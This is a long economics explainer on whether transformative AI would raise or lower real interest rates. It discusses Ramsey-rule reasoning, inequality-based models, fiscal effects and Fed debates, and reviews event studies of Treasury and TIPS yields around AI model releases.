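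The direction of the effect depends on the assumption that capital counts towards a household's share of AI but bonds do not. If bonds counted equally, they would earn the same premium, and the interest rate would match the ordinary return on capital. Extra saving would then lower the interest rate. The assumption has some merit, since nobody knows when AI will arrive and a bondholder might switch to AI assets too late. But a desire to own AI does not by itself imply high interest rates, and AI lowers them in Maresca's 2026 model (abstract posted on Marginal Revolution).

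### Does growth make an extra dollar less valuable?

The Ramsey argument assumes that people anticipate growth and that growth reduces the value of an extra dollar. Either assumption could fail.

People who don't see a boom coming will not save less because of it. Chow and colleagues reply that investors in financial markets could still foresee it, and would then sell long-term bonds now. But selling makes sense only if rates will in fact be high during the boom. If households remained short-sighted even then, they would not try to borrow against next year's income, so the rise in rates would have to come entirely from demand for capital.

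People may also judge their consumption against other people's. If well-being depended only on the gap between a person's consumption and the average, growth would leave the value of an extra dollar unchanged, as the previous section explained. Chow and colleagues respond that few people care only about that gap.

A stronger reply is that people probably don't measure the gap between themselves and others in dollars. After thirty years of 30% growth, someone who now spends $40,000 a year would spend about $100 million, as would their neighbours, and a $1,000 advantage would hardly be noticeable. If people compare themselves with others in percentage terms, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to average consumption, even for someone who cares only about status, so the interest rate is again 31%.

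New goods are a more serious difficulty. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is the horse. A person with fifty horses would gain little from another, and might conclude that wealth soon stops being useful. The invention of antibiotics or recorded music would make additional wealth useful again. In an abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell argues that people nearly satiated with today's goods can still have good reason to save a lot, because money will be more useful when new products exist.

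Allowing for this adds one term to the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ − a

Here a is the annual rate at which new goods raise the value of an extra dollar to someone whose spending stays the same. With σ = 1, new goods would cancel the effect of 30% growth only if a were also 30%. At that rate, the value of an extra dollar to that person would double in less than three years. But a single new product that people badly want more of, such as the life-extending treatment in the previous section, could be enough to cancel the effect of growth.

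Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates* (2025), extends the argument to better versions of existing goods. He argues that if televisions improve while their price stays the same, a dollar buys more enjoyment later, so people should save more and interest rates could fall. For quality improvements, this holds only if σ is above 1. If quality doubles, each dollar buys twice as much quality, but people already have twice as much, so they value any addition less. These two effects cancel when σ = 1, and the second is larger when σ is lower. This condition doesn't apply to entirely new goods, since people have none of them to begin with.

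Faster innovation might not appear as faster measured growth. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. People gradually shift nearly all their spending to music, so measured growth falls towards 1%, even though they have as much food as they would have had without the invention, plus the music. An economist who put measured growth into the Ramsey rule could be badly wrong about how much an extra dollar was worth.

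The forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* makes the new-goods objection. A commenter replies that new goods have so far slowed the decline in the value of an extra dollar as people get richer, but have not reversed it. The commenter thinks most investors who expect AI to make them richer would expect this pattern to continue.

The cross-country results fit that view, because the coefficients are positive even though countries acquired many new goods over the period. But the larger sample includes many emerging economies, where growth often means getting more of what rich countries already have. AI would have to produce growth in the richest countries too, where new goods probably matter more.

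Even a small chance that an extra dollar stays as valuable to investors as it is now can greatly lower long-term bond yields. Suppose explosive growth is certain and begins today, but there is a 10% chance that new goods will keep an extra dollar that valuable. If investors were sure of that outcome, they would accept a yield of 1%, equal to their pure time preference. Averaging the bond prices for the two outcomes as before gives a thirty-year yield of 9%, compared with 31% if the boom were sure to make an extra dollar less valuable.

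## How could AI lower interest rates instead?

If new goods kept money valuable, everyone would have more reason to save. AI could also lower interest rates by affecting people unequally. Average consumption could rise quickly while many people became poorer and saved what they could, and those who became richer might save most of their gains. In three models from 2026 that build on such differences, AI eventually lowers the real interest rate. Separately, AI could lower interest rates on US government debt if it raised tax revenue and so made the debt safer.

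### Workers who cannot buy shares

In Maresca's 2026 model (abstract posted on Marginal Revolution), AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. Some people depend on wages and can't buy shares or other risky investments. They save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power," according to Maresca, quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. Their savings go into safe assets, which pushes up bond prices until the safe interest rate is close to zero. Shares still offer high returns, so the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%.

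If shareholders borrowed to buy more shares, they would push the interest rate back up, but risk could stop them from borrowing even at a rate near zero, as an invented example shows. Workers earn 60% of all income and shareholders earn 40%. Next year total income will grow by 11%, but workers' income will fall by 2%, so shareholders' income will grow by about 30%. With σ = 1 and pure time preference of 1%, workers would lend at any rate above −1%, and shareholders would borrow at any rate below about 32%. Without risk, and with free trade between the two groups, they would settle on 12%, the rate the Ramsey rule gives for average growth of 11%. Workers would lend shareholders part of this year's income, and both groups' spending would grow by 11%.

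Inequality alone therefore does not lower the interest rate. But suppose shareholders face an even chance that their consumption will almost double or fall by a third. Their consumption still rises by about 30% on average. An extra dollar would be worth about half as much to them as today in the good case and one and a half times as much in the bad case. On average, it would be worth about as much as today. They would therefore refuse to borrow at rates much above zero, even though they expect to earn more than 30% on their shares. A legal or practical limit on borrowing would have a similar effect.

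This also weakens the reply by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish that the richest investors influence prices most. Rich investors who expect a boom may still value a safe bond highly if most of their wealth could collapse.

Maresca's result would weaken if wages kept rising, or if workers could share in the boom, for instance through pension funds that own AI companies or taxes on AI profits. The assumption that most people own few shares is realistic for the United States, where the richest 10% of households own almost 90% of shares and mutual funds, according to Horwich. However, there is no sign yet of the extra saving. Horwich reports that the US personal saving rate has generally fallen since AI came to public attention and is now near its historical low.

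In Maresca's 2025 model, the same fear of losing wages raises interest rates, because everyone can swap bonds for a stake in AI. In the 2026 model, the savers who most fear losing wages can buy only bonds, so rates fall. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities." According to the 2026 abstract, the effect on today's bond yields is negative but small at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

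### Saving by the rich

Interest rates could also fall because the people who profit from AI save more. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy in which workers own nothing and spend their wages, while capital owners enjoy being wealthy for its own sake. As AI takes over tasks that people used to do, a larger share of income goes to the owners. In the long run, the real interest rate is:

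r = ρ / (1 + θW)

W is the owners' wealth, and θ (theta) measures how strongly they want to hold it. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the interest rate is 2%. If the owners become three times as wealthy, the rate falls to 1%. Without this desire to hold wealth (θ = 0), the rate stays at 4% however rich they become.

A low interest rate makes it worthwhile to maintain a large stock of capital, which keeps the owners rich. The economy can therefore settle in one of two stable states, one with little AI capital and a higher interest rate, the other with a lot of AI capital and a lower rate. Ordinarily, returns on capital would fall too quickly to sustain the second state. In Caballero's model, they stay level for a while because AI capital does the work of extra employees, which keeps other capital productive.

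Investors who judged returns correctly would never move the economy from the first position to the second. It takes a period of excessive optimism, during which share prices rise, companies invest heavily and the interest rate goes up. If capital really earns 2% but investors believe it earns 5%, they will demand 5% on a loan too. Their optimism fades as results come in:

excess return expected after t years = initial expectation / (1 + ht)

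Here h measures how fast investors learn, not the hazard rate. If h is 0.2, their expectation falls to half its initial level after five years and to a quarter after fifteen. If companies have built enough capital by then, the economy settles at the lower interest rate. If not, share prices crash and the economy gradually returns to where it started.

Low interest rates do not keep share prices at their boom levels, even if the transition succeeds. The ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its equipment is the same in both steady states. The richer economy has more capital, but each unit is no more expensive. Wages end up higher, although workers' share of total income falls.

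The rich do seem to save more, as Caballero assumes. Mian, Straub and Sufi found in *What Explains the Decline in r\*?* that the top 10% of US households by income within each age group save a share of their income 10 to 20 percentage points higher than everyone else. This group's share of income also rose by almost 15 percentage points between the early 1980s and 2019. Together, these mean high-income households saved an extra 3 to 3.5% of national income.

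So far, though, AI has made rich Americans spend more. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose 80% between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and late July 2026. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed whom Horwich interviewed, estimates that people spend about three cents a year of each extra dollar of share wealth, which adds between 0.5% and 1% of GDP to consumption. Higher share prices don't increase the supply of goods, so this spending pushes interest rates up. That fits the boom phase of Caballero's model but cannot confirm the later fall in rates. Caballero chose the model's numbers for illustration, so they can't be used to estimate how far rates would fall or when.

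### Weak demand

Extra saving pays for new capital only if companies want to invest. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) consider what happens if they don't. In their model, workers again spend everything they earn, and capital owners, who represent the richest 10%, value wealth for its own sake. AI raises the share of tasks that machines perform from 40% to 43%, and the owners' share of income rises by the same amount. With everyone employed and enough new capital in place, the economy could produce 10% more than before.

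But suppose the central bank leaves the real interest rate where it was. Each company saves money by replacing workers, but when they all do it, workers have less to spend and companies sell less. Because workers spend exactly what they earn, the owners' income has to equal their own consumption plus companies' investment. Automation does not change that total at a given interest rate, so the owners' income stays the same. Their share of output has risen from 40% to 43%, so output has to fall to 40/43 of its old level, a drop of 7%.

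Automation eventually lowers the natural rate, the real interest rate consistent with full employment. This is because a lower rate is needed to prevent the slump, by encouraging owners to consume and companies to invest. At first, though, the natural rate rises, because companies need to invest heavily to automate. It falls from the beginning only if investment is slow and costly to expand. Fornaro and Wolf also consider a version in which safe bonds yield five percentage points less than other capital, and initially yield 0.5%. The natural rate then falls below zero, and the central bank cannot cut rates far enough to prevent unemployment. Employment subsidies would help, because workers would spend the money.

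Fornaro and Wolf set out to show that a slump is possible, not to predict one, and they cite a correlation that Cho and Williams (2026) found between workers' share of income and the natural rate. Fornaro and Wolf's result depends on AI reducing that share, and it concerns a single rise in the level of output. They accept that a lasting rise in growth might increase investment and owners' consumption enough to strengthen demand. The model is therefore a poor guide to interest rates in an economy growing by 30% a year.

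### Safer government debt

Yields on US government bonds could fall even if the underlying real interest rate rose. Lenders want compensation for the risk that the government will struggle with its debts or let inflation erode them. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that faster growth would reduce that risk, because tax revenue responds to growth much more than spending does.

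They rely on estimates from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress. If productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion, but mandatory spending, mostly on pensions and health care, would fall by only $43 billion. The total deficit would grow by $388 billion, less than the $529 billion difference between those figures, presumably because the government would pay lower interest rates. Faster growth would reduce the deficit, because it moves people into higher tax brackets while spending on Medicare and Medicaid depends mainly on how many people grow old. Social Security links a new retiree's first pension to wages but raises it afterwards only in line with prices.

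Kung and colleagues then calculate how much more valuable the government's debt would become. Its market value is now $32.1 trillion.

| Extra growth per year | Gain if real interest rates rise with growth | Gain if real interest rates stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $1.3 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 0.5 percentage points | $6.5 trillion | $13.3 trillion |

In the first column of gains, which Kung and colleagues prefer, real interest rates eventually rise about one for one with growth. Higher rates cancel roughly half the benefit. With an extra half point of growth, federal debt would reach 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

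A gain of $1.3 trillion is about 4% of the debt's value. Kung and colleagues say that nominal yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if markets fully priced it in, though elsewhere they put the fall at 1.01 points. They divide the larger figure into 0.39 points for lower expected inflation, 0.44 for a smaller premium on long-term bonds, and 0.17 for the extra value that investors place on owning safe, easily traded assets. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the investment firm PIMCO, cites their work and suggests that better public finances could help lower the real natural rate. The calculation supports only the weaker claim that Treasury yields could fall, because none of its three components requires a lower natural rate.

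Even that claim depends on politics. On the CBO's forecasts, the government's deficits over the next thirty years, excluding interest payments, have a present value of $12.5 trillion. Investors who pay $32.1 trillion for the debt must therefore be counting on surpluses after 2055 worth $44.6 trillion today. Kung and colleagues chose that figure to match the market price, and nobody knows how the government would achieve it. Congress could also give away any windfall, as it did with the 2001 and 2003 tax cuts, which used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

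The estimates also assume that AI-driven growth would be taxable in the usual way. If AI shifted income from wages to profits, payroll tax revenue would grow more slowly than GDP. A reader of the post also pointed out that bond yields would fall only if investors had not already expected the extra growth.

### The dispute at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets a short-term nominal interest rate called the policy rate. In early 2026 its officials disagreed about whether AI was a reason to cut it. According to Krugman's *No, AI Doesn’t Justify Lower Interest Rates*, Fed governor Stephen Miran, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Kevin Warsh, then the nominee for Fed chair, said it was. They argued that AI would make workers more productive, which would reduce costs and inflation, leaving room for lower rates. According to Dudley's *AI Is No Excuse for the Fed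 to Cut Interest Rates* (2026), Warsh and Bessent wanted the Fed to cut rates before the productivity gains appeared in the data.

Other officials thought AI would raise the natural rate, which they usually call the neutral rate. Fed vice chair Philip Jefferson said in February that lasting increases in productivity growth would probably raise it, "at least temporarily" (The Star's *Fed sees AI lifting neutral interest rate*, 2026). Governor Michael Barr said later that month that the AI boom was unlikely to justify a lower policy rate. He said higher productivity could raise the natural rate in the long run, and data centres' demand for energy could raise prices sooner (InvestmentNews' *Fed’s Barr signals patience on rates, warns AI boom could be inflationary*). Barr thinks the natural rate has already risen, but only slightly (Newsquawk's *Fed's Barr (voter) says R* has risen slightly but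 not dramatically*).

Warsh and Miran's claim is mainly about inflation, while Barr's is partly about the long-run real rate. Both could be right. A common rule of thumb for central banks shows how:

policy rate = natural rate + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2%)

Suppose the natural rate is 1% and inflation is 3%, the level Barr (2026) reported in February in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* The rule gives a policy rate of 4.5%. If AI brings inflation down to 2% and changes nothing else, the policy rate falls to 3%. If AI also raises the natural rate to 2%, the policy rate falls only to 4%. Borrowers would then see a half-point cut, but the real interest rate would have risen from 1.5% to 2%.

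Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, said in May 2026 that the right policy depends on whether people see the productivity boom coming, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026). In 1995 few people did, so output rose before spending and the Fed had room for lower rates. By 1999 the boom was widely known and share prices reflected it. As in the Ramsey argument, people who anticipate a boom spend more before it arrives. Demand then rises before the economy can meet it, which calls for higher policy rates.

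The evidence up to August 2026 looks more like 1999 than 1995. Horwich found no productivity boom in economy-wide US figures, and software prices were flat or rising even though programmers were among the first to use AI heavily. McKay judged that AI had so far increased demand more than it had increased the economy's capacity. Ordinary households did not seem to be spending in anticipation of higher incomes, but rising share prices had a similar effect. Fornaro and Wolf give another reason to expect inflation first. Automation can lower the real wage at which everyone finds work. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so full employment may require prices to rise instead.

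Warsh has accepted part of this. After becoming chair, he said that spending on AI would raise measured prices over the following year, but that AI would be "structurally disinflationary" in the long run. Blockworks reports that he then voted to leave the policy rate unchanged.

The disagreement about the longer run is again about who receives the gains. In *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel*, Governor Lisa Cook said that AI investment may already have pushed the natural rate above its pre-pandemic level, but that this could reverse once the productivity gains arrive, or if well-off people receive a larger share of income. In Caballero's model and in Fornaro and Wolf's, the rate also rises and then falls.

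Bonds of different maturities would respond differently to that sequence. If investors expected AI to raise real short-term rates by one percentage point for ten years and then lower them by one point for the next twenty, the ten-year real yield would rise by one point. The thirty-year yield, which is roughly the average of expected short-term rates over the bond's life, would fall by a third of a point.

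## What do bond prices show so far?

In theory, AI could either raise or lower real interest rates, so economists have looked for its effect in bond prices. Real yields are high and rising, as they would be if investors expected fast growth. But yields have tended to fall when AI companies release new models.

### The level of real yields

Ten-year TIPS yielded 2.95% on 3 December 2026 (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). Ordinary ten-year Treasury notes yielded 5.08%, so investors expected inflation to average a little over 2%. Thirty-year TIPS yielded about 2.95% on 24 September (Kotok 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*). The Treasury sells no twenty-year TIPS, but older TIPS with twenty years left usually yield between the ten-year and thirty-year rates.

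Five years earlier, real yields were negative. Ten-year TIPS sold at a yield of −0.94% in September 2021, after −1.02% at the previous auction (investingLive, *US sells 10-year TIPS at -0.939% vs -0.917% WI*, 2021). The yield had climbed to 0.23% by May 2022 (investingLive, *US sells 10-year TIPS +0.232% vs +0.20% WI*, 2022) and to 2.07% by November 2024 (Enna, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 2.071%*, 2024). So more than one point of the four-point rise since 2021 had already happened six months before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. After November 2024, yields slipped a little, then rose by about a point in the year to December 2026.

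Under the Ramsey rule, with σ = 1 and pure time preference of 1%, a yield of 2.95% corresponds to consumption growth of about 2% a year. Nobody who was sure of 30% growth would accept that yield. But because a chance of explosive growth raises long-term yields so little, 2.95% is compatible with a wide range of probabilities of such growth. The table uses the earlier example, in which a boom might begin after ten years, and shows how the probability consistent with this yield depends on what the thirty-year rate would be if there were no chance of a boom.

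| Thirty-year real rate with no chance of a boom | Chance of a boom implied by a 2.95% yield |
|---|---|
| 2.95% | 0% |
| 2.5% | 12% |
| 2% | 24% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.5% | 52% |

Nobody observes the rate in the first column, and real yields have moved by four points in five years, so every row is defensible. But the level of yields does rule out near-certainty of a boom, because a 90% chance of one would require a rate below −4% without it.

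Comparing maturities narrows this a little. The Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at a yield of 2.65% in mid-September 2026 (杨, *美国10年期通胀保值国债中标收益率创2008年危机来最高*, "US ten-year TIPS auction yield is the highest since the 2008 crisis"), about 0.3 percentage points below the thirty-year yield a week later. If the whole gap reflected a possible boom after 2036, it would imply about an 8% chance of one. That is probably too high, since investors usually want extra return for holding longer bonds. But the chance of a boom before 2036 would raise both yields and might not show up in the gap at all.

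The latest rise in Treasury yields looks more like investors preparing for tighter monetary policy than changing their expectations for the 2040s. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase in ten-year yields since February 2026 was in real yields, so higher expected inflation cannot account for it. But over the year to early December, the two-year yield rose by 1.34 percentage points, more than the ten-year yield's 0.96, according to *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (EconoTimes, 2026). Consumer prices had risen 4.1% in the year to October, and traders thought the Federal Reserve would almost certainly raise its policy rate in December.

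### Yields around new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi avoid the problem of the unknown baseline by studying changes in yields instead of levels. If investors think AI could transform the economy, a surprisingly good model should change even the price of a government bond, which has no direct connection to AI.

They collected the release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Each of these companies had a model in the top ten of a popular leaderboard more than 60% of the time. The 31 models have 30 release dates because GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out on the same day. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025.

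For each date, Andrews and Farboodi measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before the release to 15 days after, and again with 30 days on each side. They start before the release because news leaks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 a week early. With so many releases, the windows often overlap, so they use a regression that adds up the effects of every release whose window includes a given day:

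change in yield on day t = sum of α(t − release date) + other news

Here α(j) is the average effect on the jth day after a release, or before it if j is negative. The total change is the sum of the estimates of α over the window. The method assumes that all releases have the same effect, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks after the release. Most of the fall began in the ten to fifteen trading days before the release. Yields on both ordinary Treasuries and TIPS followed this pattern, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the fall.

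Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Forecasters on the site predict when a single AI system will first pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on several tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly around the first group of releases and did not change significantly around the second.

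### Could the pattern be chance?

Bond yields move all the time. In November 2026, the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026). That rise is nearly three times the average effect that Andrews and Farboodi are trying to detect with only 30 dates.

Their permutation test compares the real release dates with random ones. It picks 30 trading days at random, keeping the same number in each calendar year as in the real list, and repeats the whole calculation with those dates. Doing this 5,000 times shows how often random dates produce a change as extreme as the real one. The test is valid if the timing of releases within a year is as good as random. That may be false, for instance if one company rushes out a model because a rival has just released one.

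The time-shift test allows for such clustering. It keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, so that each release is matched with yields from the wrong dates. If yields fall much more under the real alignment than under the shifted ones, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The test assumes that yield changes behaved similarly throughout the period. It also requires 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi dropped eight dates from the second half of 2025. This left only 22, which makes the test less able to detect a real effect.

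The table gives the results for ten-year TIPS. Each number is a p-value, the probability of seeing a change at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 17 that moved forecasts earlier | under 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
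| 13 that moved forecasts later | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The 30-day results are weaker because nearly all of the systematic fall happens within 15 days of a release, so the longer window mostly adds noise. If daily changes are independent, their combined noise grows with the square root of the number of days, so a 61-day window is about 40% noisier than a 31-day one.

Testing many maturities also makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance. After Andrews and Farboodi correct for this, the 15-day p-values for all releases are 0.04 in the permutation test and 0.08 in the time-shift test, while the 30-day values are 0.13 and 0.15. The results are stronger for the 17 good-news releases, with 15-day p-values of 0.007 and 0.03, but their 30-day time-shift result is not significant.

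A significant fall in one group and an insignificant change in the other do not prove that the groups differ, because 13 dates may be too few to reveal a modest fall. Andrews and Farboodi's third test addresses this problem. It ranks the releases by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then measures the correlation between the two rankings. For ten-year TIPS, the correlation was 0.61 over 15 days, far more than chance would normally produce, but only 0.22 over 30 days, which could easily be chance.

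Other events could still explain the fall in yields. GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when yields were falling for reasons unrelated to AI. But yields still fall around the good-news releases when any one, two or three dates are removed, though in some cases the fall is no longer statistically significant. The fall also remains after controls for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and it appears separately in 2023, 2024 and 2025. At long maturities, it is unusual even compared with random dates drawn only from days with other scheduled news, such as Federal Reserve meetings or inflation reports.

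The evidence that yields fell around these releases is therefore fairly good, at least over the shorter window, but it is much less clear what the fall means.

### What would the fall imply?

Andrews and Farboodi begin with a model close to the Ramsey rule, in which one representative person can insure against every risk. They look at the interest rates that today's TIPS prices imply for loans beginning ten years from now, after AI has had time to affect growth. In their model, the change in such a rate is approximately:

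change in rate ≈ Δδ + γ × Δg − ½ × γ² × n × ΔVar

Here δ is the annual probability of extinction or unlimited abundance, γ is risk aversion, n is the length of the loan in years, and Var is the variance of people's beliefs about long-run consumption growth, g. Loan length appears only in the last term because a mistake about the growth rate compounds over time. Greater uncertainty would therefore lower rates on long loans more than on short ones, while a change in growth or extinction risk would move all rates equally.

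The estimated rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release at every maturity, so uncertainty seems to have played little part. With γ = 2, the model implies that each release reduced either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or some mixture of the two.

Over 30 releases, this adds up to 1.47 points less growth or a drop of 2.93 points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome. The first would remove most of the consumption growth that people normally expect in a rich country. The second requires investors to have started with a probability of at least 2.93% a year, unless other news kept pushing it up. At that rate, the chance of extinction or unlimited abundance within thirty years is nearly 60%, a view few people would attribute to bond investors in 2022.

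Andrews and Farboodi also find the numbers surprisingly large, and they call some of the model's assumptions implausible. The model assumes that people can insure against every risk and that growth is unrelated to the chance of an extreme outcome, although more powerful AI might well increase both. They therefore consider the mechanisms from the previous section, in which AI lowers yields by shifting income, increasing the savings of the rich or making government debt safer. Under any of these, investors could become more optimistic about growth while yields fell.

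### Checks on rival explanations

Comparing ordinary Treasuries with TIPS helps to separate these explanations. Extinction or unlimited abundance would make both equally worthless. If the chance of such an outcome fell from 10% to 5%, both prices would rise by 5.6% and their ratio would not change. But around AI releases, ordinary Treasuries with maturities of nine years or more rose in price relative to TIPS, so a lower chance of extreme outcomes cannot be the only explanation. Andrews and Farboodi say they strongly reject that possibility, although the change in the ratio is only marginally significant. The direction of the change suggests that investors also came to expect less inflation in the long run.

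To test whether Treasuries had become safer, Andrews and Farboodi looked at credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. The price of five-year swaps on US government debt mostly stayed close to what would be expected around random dates, although five-year Treasury yields fell. This is evidence against a lower risk of outright default. It bears less on the argument of Kung, Lustig and Paron, who expect most of the fall in Treasury yields to come from lower inflation and a smaller premium on long-term bonds.

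Corporate bonds provide another check. If good AI news reduced only the risk of lending to the government, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should widen. The gap narrowed by a small, insignificant amount around the good-news releases and widened around the others. But AI news may also change the risk of lending to companies, particularly those borrowing to build data centres, so this test is hard to interpret.

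Neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several of the AI companies use, moved much differently from usual around the releases. This counts against any explanation in which AI news makes shareholders richer and they put their gains into bonds. But shares are much more volatile than bonds, so a gain of a few percent could have gone undetected. The result also doesn't rule out a change in expected growth, because higher profits and a higher discount rate can cancel each other in a share price.

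One prediction does fail clearly. If investors had responded mainly by expecting companies to borrow more for AI investment, yields should have risen.

None of these mechanisms explains why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. On a different Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good-news releases and by 0.5 points around the other 13. But the forecast was already above 95% by the autumn of 2023, leaving little room to rise, so this evidence comes almost entirely from a few early releases.

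### Open and closed models

All the models in the main sample are closed, so users can reach them only through the company that made them. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended an earlier version of the study to include them, covering 23 open and 24 closed models released between late 2022 and August 2025.

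The two kinds of release had opposite effects. Fifteen trading days after a closed release, thirty-year Treasury yields were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower than at the start of the window. After an open release, they were 0.11 to 0.15 points higher. TIPS yields moved in the same directions, by roughly half to two thirds as much. When Björkegren pooled all 47 models, the average change was close to zero.

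The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study implied that the models of 2023 and 2024 had together lowered long-term Treasury yields by 1.5 percentage points, which seems too large. Open models pushing yields back up would solve this problem, because the combined effect on beliefs could then have been small.

But it doesn't explain why progress in AI would lower expected growth when the model is closed and raise it when the model is open, since open and closed models use much the same technology. One possibility is that open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, which increases the demand for funds and raises interest rates. Another is that investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely. In the economic models of the previous section, interest rates fall because the gains are concentrated.

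The result could also be partly due to chance, because a researcher who tries several comparisons may find one that looks impressive by luck. Björkegren also compared releases in other ways, including by the model's performance, its distance from the best model available and its country of origin, and found no consistent differences. The difference between open and closed releases is significant at the 1% level, so it would remain significant after a modest correction for multiple comparisons. The rise after open releases is less certain on its own, and in some tests it is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

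Björkegren also found no clear difference between releases that moved Metaculus forecasts earlier and those that moved them later, contrary to Andrews and Farboodi. This may be because Björkegren included open models. If impressive closed models lower yields and impressive open models raise them, a comparison that mixes the two will show little difference. Björkegren's estimates fit this pattern but are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around the good-news releases, but the result was less significant.

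### AI news and the rise in the natural rate

A fall in yields when AI models come out would not explain why real interest rates have risen so much. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, looked for the news that caused the rise.

Four estimates of the natural rate, all based on the prices of inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS), reached a low in 2020 or 2021 and had risen by about one percentage point or more by September 2025. Each is meant to measure the average real short-term rate that investors expect between five and ten years ahead, excluding the extra return they demand for holding long-term bonds.

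Christensen and Rudebusch then added up the changes within a day of particular kinds of news. Their 26 dates for AI news follow Andrews and Farboodi's list up to September 2025, but they corrected the release of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from January 2025 to December 2024. They also compiled 52 dates with news about government taxes, spending and borrowing, and included every meeting at which the Federal Reserve set interest rates.

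| Days included | Average change in the natural rate | Range of the four estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All days since the low point | +1.16 points | +0.96 to +1.47 |
| Around fiscal news | +0.23 points | +0.17 to +0.34 |
| Around AI releases | −0.28 points | −0.35 to −0.23 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −0.23 points | −0.39 to −0.06 |

AI releases therefore did not cause the rise, at least not in the days when the models came out. Federal Reserve meetings did not cause it either, and news about government borrowing accounts for only about a fifth of it. Ignoring small overlaps between the windows, the natural rate must have risen by about 1.4 percentage points on the other days. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle and suggest looking for global causes, since the natural rate also seems to have risen in many other countries.

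Their short windows exclude much of the unrelated news that can affect yields over 31 or 61 days, and that Andrews and Farboodi may not have fully controlled for. A short window may also be long enough, because professional investors have a strong incentive to react to an important model within hours. But a three-day window misses any leak more than a day before the release, which is when Andrews and Farboodi find much of the fall. Both methods show a decline, which makes it less likely that the long windows created it. The two results are far from independent, however, because they use nearly the same dates and the same bond market. The evidence from the short windows is also borderline, since only one of the four natural-rate estimates shows a fall that is significant at the 5% level.

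Over the 75 days in the short windows around AI releases, ten-year TIPS yields fell by an average of 0.0129 percentage points a day, or nearly a full point in total. The estimated natural rate fell by less than a third of that. Most of the decline must therefore have come from the interest rates that investors expected over the next few years, or from a smaller premium on long-term bonds. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, the whole decline comes from beliefs about the distant future, so the model may exaggerate how much those beliefs changed.

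Christensen and Rudebusch do not identify the mechanism either. They mention extra saving in response to uncertainty, safer government finances, and Warsh's argument that AI will reduce inflation, but note that neither saving rates nor professional inflation forecasts support any of these explanations.

### The days between releases

Investors also learn about AI outside release days, from company earnings, data-centre contracts, research papers and their own use of the technology. If this steady flow of news made them more confident of fast growth, real yields would have risen on ordinary days. The unexplained increase of 1.4 points is large enough to include such an effect, but it could equally have causes unrelated to AI.

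Event studies also measure how prices respond to surprises. If investors expected a new model to be a great advance and it was, neither their forecast nor bond prices would change, however large a boom they expected. A small disappointment could even lower yields in a market that was confident of explosive growth. The Metaculus forecasts are meant to account for this, but bond investors may have had different expectations from Metaculus forecasters.

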